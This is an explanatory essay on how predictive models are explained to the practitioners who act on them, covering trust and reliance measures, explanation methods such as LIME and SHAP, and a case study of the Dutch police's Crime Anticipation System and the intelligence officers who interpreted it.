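# Explaining a trusted predictive model to the people who must act on it

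## Trusting a model, understanding it and learning from it

A predictive model is a computer program that takes the recorded facts of a case and estimates something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, whether a pupil will leave school without a diploma, or whether a house contains lead. Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use these models because the models predict better than staff on some tasks. The staff usually still make the decisions, so somebody has to explain the model to people who know their own field thoroughly but know little or nothing about machine learning.

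An analyst is someone who builds or interprets a predictive model for others to use. A practitioner is someone who must act on the model's output, such as a doctor, social worker or police commander. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) calls practitioners "action-takers" and says they make two decisions in each case: whether to accept or override the prediction, and what action to take.

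In medicine, the gap between model and practitioner can now be very wide. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system works in steps, choosing what to ask about the patient's history, ordering tests based on the answers and revising its hypotheses as results come in. On 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports, and on more ordinary emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These were simulated cases, the physicians worked alone,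 without specialist teams, and the scores don't measure what would happen to patients in a hospital. Still, if a physician with an average score worked through the hard cases beside this system, she would be right where it was wrong in at most 17 cases out of a hundred, and it would be right where she was wrong in at least 47. She would have good reason to listen to the system, but no obvious way to tell which of its diagnoses were wrong.

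When practitioners ask why they should believe a model, its track record is a good but incomplete answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist, and gets 94% of the test posts right. It relies partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts the classifier learned from, and 99% of those were atheist. Relying on such words would fail on posts from anywhere else, but nobody could tell that from the accuracy figure.

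Even an accurate track record is an average over many cases, and a practitioner has to decide about one. Amarasinghe and colleagues imagine a city in which 5% of homes have lead hazards, and a model whose picks turn out to have them 30% of the time. Inspectors who follow the model find six times as many hazards as they would by visiting homes at random, but it is still wrong about seven in ten of the homes it picks. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model, which means being confident that it will behave reasonably once in use, from trusting a prediction, which means being confident enough to act on it. An inspector can trust the model and still have little confidence in its prediction for a particular home.

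Practitioners also ask what they can learn from the model. It has found patterns in more cases than any of them will see in a career, and some might be worth knowing. Amarasinghe and colleagues use the example of a system that identifies the police officers most at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, in the next twelve months. Suppose its explanation for one officer points to his recent dispatches, and his superiors then find that he has gone from one high-stress call to the next. They can change his duties, and they may also rethink the roster. How useful an explanation is depends heavily on its wording. A ranking officer can use "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", though a model may well rely on features of the second kind.

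### Measuring trust, reliance and comprehension

Trust is an attitude, a practitioner's willingness to depend on a model's output, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. A common instrument is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications and cut down to a three-item version. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that scores on both versions changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and that the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Someone may trust a bad model or distrust a good one, so, as the review notes, neither a high score nor a low one establishes good judgment.

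Reliance is what the practitioner does, whatever he or she feels. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and set out the usual measures. The simplest is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the model's ÷ all decisions

Its weakness is that two parties can agree without either having influenced the other. Most of the experiments therefore run in two steps: people decide on their own, see the model's advice, and may then revise. This allows a second measure:

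switch fraction = decisions switched to match the model ÷ decisions that at first differed from it

Neither fraction takes account of whether the model was right. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and researchers disagree about how to count it. The older method includes cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the model and keeps it. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves these cases out because the person would have been wrong anyway. It covers only cases where the person and the model disagree, and measures how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice. The newer method seems better for judging a model's influence, but it requires the person's answer before they see the model's, which daily work seldom records.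 In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who were not practitioners.

Comprehension is the ability to explain what drives the model's output and to predict its output for a new case. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the first of these abilities, along with everything else defined so far. Their 83 participants each saw eight profiles of candidates for the American bar exam, with a model's prediction for each, and judged who would pass. The researchers measured reliance as agreement with the model, over-reliance as agreement with it when it was wrong, and trust with a questionnaire. To assess comprehension, they read participants' own accounts of how the model worked and whether it was fair.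 They could mark these answers because the model was so crude that it predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

Testing whether practitioners understand a model seems to be more reliable than asking them. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people saw twenty restaurant reviews that a program had labelled positive or negative, half of them wrongly. The program had trouble with negation, correctly labelling "I do not like it!" negative but labelling "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants then had to predict its labels for new sentences, and those who trusted the program more did so less accurately. How predictable participants found the program was almost unrelated to how often they predicted its labels correctly (a correlation of 0.05), though a modest link appeared after the researchers controlled for trust and other factors.

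None of these measures shows whether a practitioner has learned anything that lasts. Measuring that requires an unaided test, in which practitioners decide new cases without the model or its explanations.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. It is right in 85% of cases, while doctors on the ward are right in 75%.

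Ada accepts every answer the model gives, so she scores 85%, but she cannot name any factor it uses. The model is wrong in 15 of the hundred cases, and she follows it in all 15, so her over-reliance is total. When the hospital's computers fail for a week, her score falls back to 75%.

Ben also follows the model and scores 85% with it. But he has spent a year comparing its answers and explanations with his own first guesses, and he now scores 80% without it. He has learned enough to close half of the model's ten-point lead. A hospital that records only the decisions its doctors make with the model switched on cannot detect this difference between Ben and Ada.

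Cora understands the model better than either of the other two. She can list its main factors and usually guess its answer. But she thinks the factors are nonsense, so she decides as she always has and is right 75% of the time with or without the model. If her mistakes and the model's are independent, they will still agree in 67.5% of cases (both right in 63.75%, both wrong in 3.75%), and a careless evaluator could mistake this agreement for reliance on the model.

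Ada trusts the model without understanding it, while Cora understands it but still doesn't trust it. Ben has learned from the model, though he might not be able to explain what he learned. He does no better than Ada with this month's patients, so a manager who considered only those patients would have no reason to pay for his year of study. The benefits of that study would come during the week without computers and with patients unlike those in the model's data, and Ben might also catch some of the model's errors.

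On a yes-or-no question, each override either corrects an error by the model or introduces a new one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of those cases. Ben is right 80% of the time and the model 85%, so if he overrode it whenever he disagreed, his score would drop from 85% to 80%. To do better than the model, he has to know which of his disagreements to act on, and an explanation of the individual case might help him decide.

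### What analysts can offer as an explanation

An explanation is any account of why a model gives the output it does, for one case or in general. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations help practitioners. Four forms of explanation are common.

Feature attribution gives each input a share in one prediction. In the standard illustration, from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model says that a patient has flu; the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting for this and the absence of fatigue as counting against. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of its features, asks the model about each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

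L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where L is the mismatch between *g* and the real model *f*, π gives more weight to cases near the one in question, and Ω is the complexity of *g*. In practice the analyst caps the number of features so that a person can take them in. The other method in wide use is SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It too gives every feature an importance value for a particular prediction, and takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

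A rule-based summary is a short set of if-then rules or points that stands in for a more complex model. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) uses two levels of rules. An outer condition picks out a group of cases, and inner rules give the model's decision within that group. For example, the outer condition might select patients over 70, and an inner rule might predict a return to hospital for those who live alone. Summaries with fewer rules are easier to read. A practitioner can memorise a summary like this and use it at the bedside, which isn't possible with a new list of weights for every patient.

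An analyst can explain a model with typical examples, choosing either a handful of cases that together represent its behaviour or past cases that resemble the present one. The information shown with each case matters. Correll and colleagues showed the three most similar past candidates with their real exam results, but deliberately left out what the model would have predicted for them, to hide how it treated Black men. Everything on the screen was correct, but viewers learned only about law graduates and not about the model.

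A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the model to give another answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that alters the result, although several different ones may be more useful, particularly if the smallest involves something the applicant cannot change. The paper intends these explanations for the person the decision affects. A practitioner has to read them with more caution, because they describe what the model depends on rather than cause and effect in the world. If a patient's score would be lower with fewer past admissions, a practitioner cannot infer from this how to treat the patient.

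The fidelity of such a summary is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) compares it to accuracy, with the model's output in place of the truth. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a short rule summarises the invented hospital model, which is right in 85% of cases, with a fidelity of 90%. The rule differs from the model in 10% of cases. If the model is wrong in all of those, the rule is right in 95% of cases; if the model is right in all of them, the rule is right in 75%, and a doctor who memorises it gains nothing. An analyst who reports a rule's fidelity should therefore report its accuracy too.

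Fidelity also has limits. A LIME explanation only has to match the model near one case, and may be quite wrong about the next patient. A rule can also give the same answers as the model for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in the answers external fidelity and agreement in the reasoning internal fidelity, and notes that the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose the hospital model goes by kidney function and the rule goes by age. On a ward full of old people with failing kidneys, the two will hardly ever differ. A doctor who has learned the rule will believe she understands the model until she moves to a ward with young patients, where the two give different answers.

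## How analysts win trust for a model: interviews in industry

Analysts in industry use methods like LIME and SHAP, but much of the work of explaining a model happens in meetings with people who know the domain. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) give the fullest early account of this work in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, in industries including banking, healthcare, transport and manufacturing, for an average of 52 minutes each. Seventeen called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and most of the rest built software tools or managed products.

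Hong and colleagues sort the people around a model into three roles. Builders are the analysts who design, train and test it. Breakers know the domain well enough to notice when the model goes wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. They include doctors, business analysts, product managers and the auditors who check that a model is legal. Consumers are the practitioners. A doctor can be both a breaker and a consumer, and one interviewee was a doctor who also built models.

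These analysts wanted to interpret their models for three purposes: to find and fix faults, to help people make decisions and learn about the subject, and to build trust. One had modelled surgeons' performance mainly to learn what drove it. Almost everyone brought up trust. The analysts had to become confident in their own models, but many said that persuading others often took precedence, because colleagues who doubted the team could stop its models from being used. A data scientist in finance had spent years giving auditors, lawyers and compliance staff plots and information that they could pass on to their superiors. Once they trusted him, they let his team choose more freely among types of model.

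Persuasion may be prominent in these interviews partly because of how participants were recruited. Hong and colleagues started with acquaintances and invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate results to others, so the sample was unlikely to include analysts who don't explain their models to anyone. Engineers in general use explanation tools mainly for debugging, according to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommenders.

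### What the analysts did

Analysts began winning trust before they built a model. A data scientist in finance would ask the client to describe in ordinary words what drove the outcome, then go through the available variables with the client's team to learn which ones made sense. At a major bank, model builders and compliance staff wrote a "white paper" on what each feature meant and why using it carried no legal risk, which made later approval easier.

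Once the first version was built, analysts and domain experts agreed on test cases where they knew how the model should behave. The analysts also searched for odd cases where it might fail. The doctor who built models looked for "catastrophic misclassification", such as missing a critically ill patient. When the model got a test case wrong, some analysts tried LIME or SHAP to find out why. Many were uneasy about both. The data scientist in finance found that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next, and that SHAP was at least consistent.

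Next, the analysts showed people which features mattered most. The head of a consulting firm said that the top few were usually banal, and that the interesting ones, which a business might not know about and could perhaps influence, came fifth or sixth. Another team built people's expectations into the model to guarantee, for instance, that a higher grade average would never count against an applicant.

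The consultant used use cases and anecdotes with clients, having found that people respond to them far better than to mathematics. The doctor's team met its intended users about every three weeks and revised the model between meetings in response to their criticism. A data scientist at another healthcare company had a model with 200 features and learned that doctors had no use for a ranking of them, or even for the top ten if they couldn't act on those. The doctors named five things they always look at, and it took several more discussions to decide what the screen should show.

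Some of these steps can improve the model. A domain expert who rejects a feature or supplies a test case may expose a real fault. Others, such as telling a client a persuasive anecdote, can only make people more willing to accept the model. Cutting 200 features to five is harder to judge. It gives the doctor a list she can use, but if the model's score for a patient depends mostly on the other 195, the list does little to explain why the model disagrees with her. She is also unlikely to learn anything new from the list, because it consists of things she already looks at.

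Trusting a model because it agrees with what people already believe is risky. The consultant said clients had "superstitions" about their own business, which were mostly true but sometimes folk wisdom. In a small pilot reported in *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) showed food price forecasts to four people with experience of predictive modelling, without telling them how the forecasts worked. Trust usually rose when a forecast matched what they expected and fell when it didn't. One participant trusted the first forecast because prices usually go up. The model was a simple curve fitted to past prices and extended five years, which the researchers had chosen only for illustration, but two of the four participants gave it high trust scores.

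### The argument that people need reasons in order to improve

Hong and colleagues interviewed the chief technology officer of a software company, P18, who wanted models explained so that people could learn from them. If a model begins to predict better than the people who used to make the predictions, and nobody can explain how, those people learn that they were wrong but not why. They "can't improve their own internal predictors", P18 said, and the company gets less out of the model than it might. Every interviewee in healthcare and finance made a similar point, that without a reason a person cannot reconsider a decision or learn from the model.

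That is probably too strong. A doctor who writes down her own guess before she sees the model's, and later learns what happened to the patient, gets feedback on every case whether or not the model gives reasons. Reasons might help her learn faster by showing her which facts to attend to, but they might also make her more likely to skip the guess. Finding out would require testing people without the model's help, and Hong and colleagues do not report that any of the companies had done this. The doctor they interviewed said that in his or her organisation a person always reads the case before the computer gives its recommendation, so that the computer does not influence the person's judgement.

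A year later, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) still left evaluating explanations as a way of teaching to future research. Their paper, *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, drew on machine-learning projects at the European Central Bank, and gaining knowledge was one of the main aims of at least one project.

### Trust from those who adopt a model and those who act on it

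Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish the trust of senior decision-makers, which leads an agency to adopt a model, from the trust of the staff who must act on a particular prediction. For example, a police chief who buys a system for spotting officers at risk needs to trust the model as a whole, while a supervisor who receives a name needs to trust that prediction. Either can have this trust without the other, so a department may well pay for a system that its supervisors ignore. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that trust also depends on how stable the predictions are, what training people have had and whether they helped build the model.

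Mougan and colleagues write that managers at a central bank want aggregate evidence of how much time a model saves, how often it errs and what an error costs. The business experts whose work the model changes want to understand single decisions. Because a SHAP chart is itself hard to read, they may need "an explanation of an explanation". Some organisations, including the Dutch police, have specialist staff to explain model output in this way. Mougan and colleagues also suggest running the model alongside the existing process for a while, so that the experts can see whether it does at least as well. This seems a sounder way to win trust than most of the others, because if the model is bad, the experts can learn to distrust it.

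Practitioners can have their own motives for wanting an explanation. At one bank in Hong and colleagues' study, the sales staff wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations that showed how to turn a refusal into an approval. An analyst who provided them would be popular with the staff whether or not the extra loans were good.

Explanation had a smaller role in more recent interviews. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. Interviewees put accuracy and regulatory compliance first, and saw a system without them as a liability however transparent it was. Once those requirements were met, ease of understanding was a "gateway to adoption" that affected whether people trusted and used the tool.

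### Telling experts how well a model performs

Accuracy comes first, so the analyst has to convey it, and this often goes badly. *Are Metrics Enough?* (Suh, Appleby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company about models that predict a number. The typical data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times per interview, and the typical subject expert 3.5 times. The experts wanted to know where a score came from and what would count as a good one. One expert said that people in her position would often be too embarrassed to admit they hadn't understood. One data scientist described putting the definitions in an appendix in case somebody asked.

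The experts all wanted to hear about a model's weaknesses early. One, thinking of a water quality model, pointed out that people would drink the water based on its predictions. Data scientists complained that nobody had settled what would count as good enough. After months of work produced a result that one data scientist had thought impossible, the experts asked whether the error was still too large.

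About six months later, Suh and colleagues tested their advice on four of the six experts. Each expert saw two presentations of a new model that might replace an old one. The first, about the fuel consumption of cars, gave the usual table of error metrics. The second, about house prices in California, added definitions, a description of the data, four kinds of chart, and examples where the new model did worse than the old one, with reasons. The experts rated the helpfulness of each addition from 1 to 7. Apart from the charts, the examples of failure scored highest, at 6.75, while a slide inviting questions scored 5.5. Among the charts, a heat map of where the errors fell scored 7, and a bar chart of the size of every error scored 2.75 because nobody could see what it was meant to show.

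It is encouraging that experts like hearing about a model's failures, since an analyst who wants to persuade them might hide the failures. But only four people rated how helpful they found the material, they all rated it in the same order, and the new model was more accurate both times. Nobody knows whether the better presentation would have helped them reject a bad model.

### Analysts who misread their own explanations

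All this assumes that analysts understand the explanations they pass on. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned over $50,000, and planted common faults in the data and the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values, and the model's predictions jumped at age 38. Each participant had one of two explanation tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so that anyone can plot the curves and look at them.

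The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. Only four questioned the jump at age 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Still, they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and, though not sure why, concluded that it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

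Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same model. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. For roughly half the participants, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it ready to some degree. One participant who saw a scrambled chart put together a story about education, marriage and full-time work that "makes actual sense".

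Participants drew on stories of this kind when asked how they would convince a customer, and some would have just asked the customer to trust their judgement. An analyst could give a practitioner a fluent account of a faulty model and sincerely believe it. Hong and colleagues' interviewees valued use cases and anecdotes, but an analyst can tell an anecdote about a scrambled chart as easily as about an accurate one.

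The picture may be less bleak in practice. The participants had not built the model, and those in the survey spent only about 44 minutes on it. An analyst who has worked with a model for months should notice more. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. GAM charts were easier to read than SHAP charts. Participants who used the tools as intended, to look for problems, tended to argue against using the model.

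### What hospital staff did with an explanation

A more basic weakness of interviews with analysts, as evidence about practitioners, is that they record what analysts say they did and how they believe people responded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly heard the data scientists' side. The doctor in their study wanted a way to tell whether explanations improved decisions, which suggests that even the people providing the explanations did not know.

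*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026) reports both what practitioners said and what they did. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent over the next 30 days, and then suggests changes to the shift plan. Sixteen staff at one hospital tried it. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up such plans, and four were nurses.

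In part of the scheduling study, staff saw forecasts with and without a shaded band showing how uncertain they were. A wide band meant an uncertain day, but many people looked at how high the band rose instead of how wide it was, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. When asked to name the most or least certain days, the staff averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, although they scored at least 0.94 when asked which days needed action. Adding the band lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. The experts at the pharmaceutical company had asked for openness about a model's limits, but the scheduling study shows that people can misread information about those limits.

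In the other part, each person saw six suggestions with a brief reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Eleven people found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their confidence and their scores on a trust questionnaire hardly changed either. If Rollwagen and colleagues had only interviewed participants, they would have concluded that explanations increase acceptance. With 16 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the interviews implied.

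The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When reasons were on the screen, the typical share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, and the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons replaced checking, because people who read a justification felt reassured and looked less at the plan. That may be right, but the reasons also gave people more to read, which would lower the plan's share even if they checked it just as carefully. The study measured how many suggestions people accepted, not whether those suggestions were good, so it cannot show whether people checked too little. That would take experiments that score each decision against a correct answer.

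## Dutch police: officers who translate crime predictions

From 2015 to 2025 the Dutch police used a model that estimated where and when crime was likely, and staff at local stations had the job of explaining its output to their colleagues. Lauren Waardenburg, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, followed one group of these staff from October 2016 to April 2019. Her fullest account is a chapter of her thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), and she published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva in 2022. She could watch what happened to a prediction after the analysts handed it over, which an interviewer could not have done.

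### The Crime Anticipation System

The police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves. Its lead developer, whom Waardenburg calls Dennis, had been a data miner in marketing and took the idea from PredPol, an American system. He and his colleagues divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and used three years of records for each, in 76 snapshots about two weeks apart. Each snapshot contained 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the residents, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Each snapshot also recorded whether the crime being predicted then occurred.

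The data scientists fitted a logistic regression to these records. A model of this type gives every variable a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Here the x's are a square's values and the b's are the weights. If p passed a threshold, the square appeared in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Staff could view the map for each type of crime and each four-hour block of the coming week.

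Police managers were supposed to use the map to decide how many officers to schedule and where to send them, relying less on gut feeling. CAS predicted where crimes would happen, and its developers left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. Police in Chicago also used predictions about which people would commit crimes or become victims (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020).

Dennis doubted that patrol officers would study a statistical map. The police therefore gave the task of interpreting it to a back-office group who had until then searched databases on request, and renamed them intelligence officers. The group had low status. In *Hotspots and blind spots*, an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, one of them described the old department as a shelter for officers with back problems or illnesses (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018).

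After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy proposed that intelligence officers update each prediction with local news, add useful information and explain why the model had predicted the crime. The data scientists agreed, but saw no need for the officers to understand the model. The officers would therefore have to explain predictions without seeing what had produced them. Dennis gave an example of such an explanation, which was a reasonable guess about burglary but did not come from CAS. If CAS predicted burglaries in an area with a drug problem, perhaps the burglars were addicts, who seldom prepare much, and so perhaps the houses had bad locks.

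### Messenger, interpreter and curator

At first the intelligence officers passed on everything, a role Waardenburg calls "messenger". To collect a week's predictions, they selected 42 time blocks for each of four types of crime, 168 in all, and typed the results into a Word document. The list averaged 28 times and 56 places. The officers were afraid to omit a prediction that might come true, and one of them assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers didn't, and said they tended to ignore anything so broad.

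The intelligence officers then tried to interpret the predictions. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, and one officer said that even the top three variables would help. Another, Fred, wanted to know because the reason would affect his advice. If a prediction rested on past burglaries, he could recommend patrols, but if it rested on the residents' wealth, he would rather warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables and maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

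That is hard to accept for a logistic regression. An analyst can multiply each variable's weight by the difference between a square's value and the average, sort the results, and read off the top three. The list would need careful reading, because many crime variables overlap and the model can divide weight between them somewhat arbitrarily. It would also show what raised the score, which may not be what causes burglaries. But it would often have been enough for Fred to choose between patrols and locks. Waardenburg describes the barrier between the model and the intelligence officers as impassable, though she also calls CAS a relatively simple example of its kind. The way the police were organised seems a more likely obstacle than the mathematics. The data scientists worked in another building and met with intelligence officers only about twice a year.

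The intelligence officers, left to themselves, searched the police records for reasons behind the predictions and seem to have found a real fault in CAS. It often predicted burglaries in the morning. When a family leaves home at 8:00 and finds a broken window at 18:00, the report gives the whole period, and the officers worked out that CAS was probably counting only the start. With five such burglaries, that method puts all five between 8:00 and 12:00. Spreading each one evenly over the ten hours puts two in that block, two between 12:00 and 16:00, and one after 16:00. The data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS had predicted car break-ins where cars were not allowed, Dennis insisted that the place was a car park.

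The intelligence officers had more success with the police. They sat down with patrol officers over a printed prediction and asked about the houses, the locks and the street lighting. Managers told them to keep the advice short and to "dare" to add suspects. The intelligence officers cut the weekly list to five times and two places, and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This made the list more believable, but it also removed the predictions from which the police were most likely to learn something new.

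Waardenburg and colleagues describe a case from June 2018 in which CAS predicted a high risk of nuisance. An intelligence officer called Louisa searched the police databases for somebody who might be connected with it, and added a suspect to the briefing slide. Several officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. Louisa had made that link herself, because CAS did not make predictions about people.

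The choice of predictions could also have little to do with the risk of crime. One day in November 2017, Louisa had four burglary hotspots to choose from, two familiar and two new. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought the old ones would bore patrol officers.

In the last role, curator, the intelligence officers largely replaced CAS with an Excel tool for labelling and searching police reports, which they had the local IT desk build. The tool calculated likely times from the whole period in each report. The officers first used the tool to look for problems, then checked whether CAS's predictions matched, and eventually stopped referring to CAS. Their advice to managers shrank to one slide without sources, for example a recommendation to test drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. The head of their department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from the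 managers, who he thought just needed a clear recommendation. The managers looked at their phones during these presentations, but usually followed the advice afterwards.

### More faith in the algorithm, less use of it

Waardenburg and colleagues had already found by 2018 that patrol officers came to think more highly of the algorithm even as the advice came to depend more on the intelligence officers' judgement. One patrol officer had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the "machine must really be a monster". Another distrusted neighbourhood officers because he considered them subjective and thought they had their own agendas, while the data might point to a different crime in a different part of town. But the advice on the briefing slide was also largely a colleague's opinion. The intelligence officers had reduced a messy map to a few clean lines and added material from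 other databases, so the people at the briefing could not easily tell which parts came from CAS.

Managers also had faith in the system because burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year. The station won a national award for the largest reduction, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. The largest fall in the country may also have followed an unusually bad year, after which burglaries would be likely to drop anyway. Even if the predictions helped, the intelligence officers were already deleting and rewriting them at the time.

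| | What they trusted | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Their own methods | How they had built CAS, but little about police work or what became of the predictions |
| Intelligence officers | Police records and their own judgement, more than CAS | The list of inputs and the needs of the police, but not why a given square was red |
| Police managers | The intelligence officers, and CAS through them | Neither the model nor the fact that the advice had largely stopped depending on it |
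| Patrol officers | Data and algorithms, more than a colleague's judgement | That CAS used many variables, which some took as a reason not to question it |

An evaluator measuring the managers' reliance on CAS would have found it very high, even after the intelligence officers had stopped using the system. No one was well placed to notice the discrepancy, because the head of data science believed that the officers were using the predictions to make police operations smarter and better, and the managers assumed that people who knew CAS had thought the advice through.

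### The case for and against intermediaries

Managers ignored 56 places a week and acted on two, so somebody had to shorten the list. The intelligence officers could also take account of things that were not yet in the data, such as the arrest of a burglar. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, on the Dutch site Website voor de politie, defends this division of labour, in which the police team makes the decision and uses the data to notice underlying problems. It gives the example of central Utrecht in spring 2018, where most serious crime was falling but thieves kept breaking into cars in car parks. Ordinary crime figures showed this as well, so the example supports having people investigate local problems more than it supports having CAS. The intelligence officers' judgement may even have been more accurate than the model's, but nobody compared them.

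Invented reasons are a problem because the police act on them. Fred reasons that the cause of a prediction determines whether to send a patrol or talk to residents about locks, so a wrong guess can lead to the wrong response. A guess about a suspect is worse, because it directs police attention at a person based on a prediction about a place.

Mistakes were also hard to correct. The data scientists dismissed the faults intelligence officers reported, and patrol officers who knew the suspect deferred to the intelligence department. Patrols did not help much either. Officers reported at the end of a shift that they had gone to the hotspot and seen nothing, which could mean that they had deterred a burglar or that none had planned to come.

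Waardenburg recommends clear limits and close monitoring to stop intermediaries from replacing the predictions they are meant to translate. The police could simply have marked on each slide what came from CAS and what an intelligence officer had added. They could also have kept the deleted predictions and compared them with later burglary reports. Because the police had not sent extra patrols to those places because of CAS, the comparison would have been a fairly clean test of both the model and the people who overruled it.

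### How far one station's story goes

Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing a department of about 15 people in one large city, and she and her co-authors also drew on 33 formal interviews. She took part in the work and taught new intelligence officers to use CAS, which gave her unusual access but may also have led her to see things as the officers did. She began more than a year after the police introduced CAS, so she and her co-authors reconstructed part of the messenger period from interviews and documents. Intelligence officers from other stations, whom she met at regional and national gatherings, also spoke of the need to replace predictions, so other departments probably did this too.

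The evidence that faith in the algorithm grew is weaker. The 2018 paper is based on 23 months of observation and interviews with six patrol officers, without a questionnaire repeated over time. It is better evidence that some officers held these views than that views changed across the station. The study also did not measure the accuracy of CAS or of the advice that replaced it, so we cannot tell from it whether the public was better or worse off.

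### The end of CAS

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. By then the model was simpler, because it had stopped using neighbourhood statistics on income and household type after 2022. It relied on police records of crimes in and around a square over 12 weeks and of known suspects living nearby. With so few inputs, the explanation the intelligence officers had once asked for would have been short.

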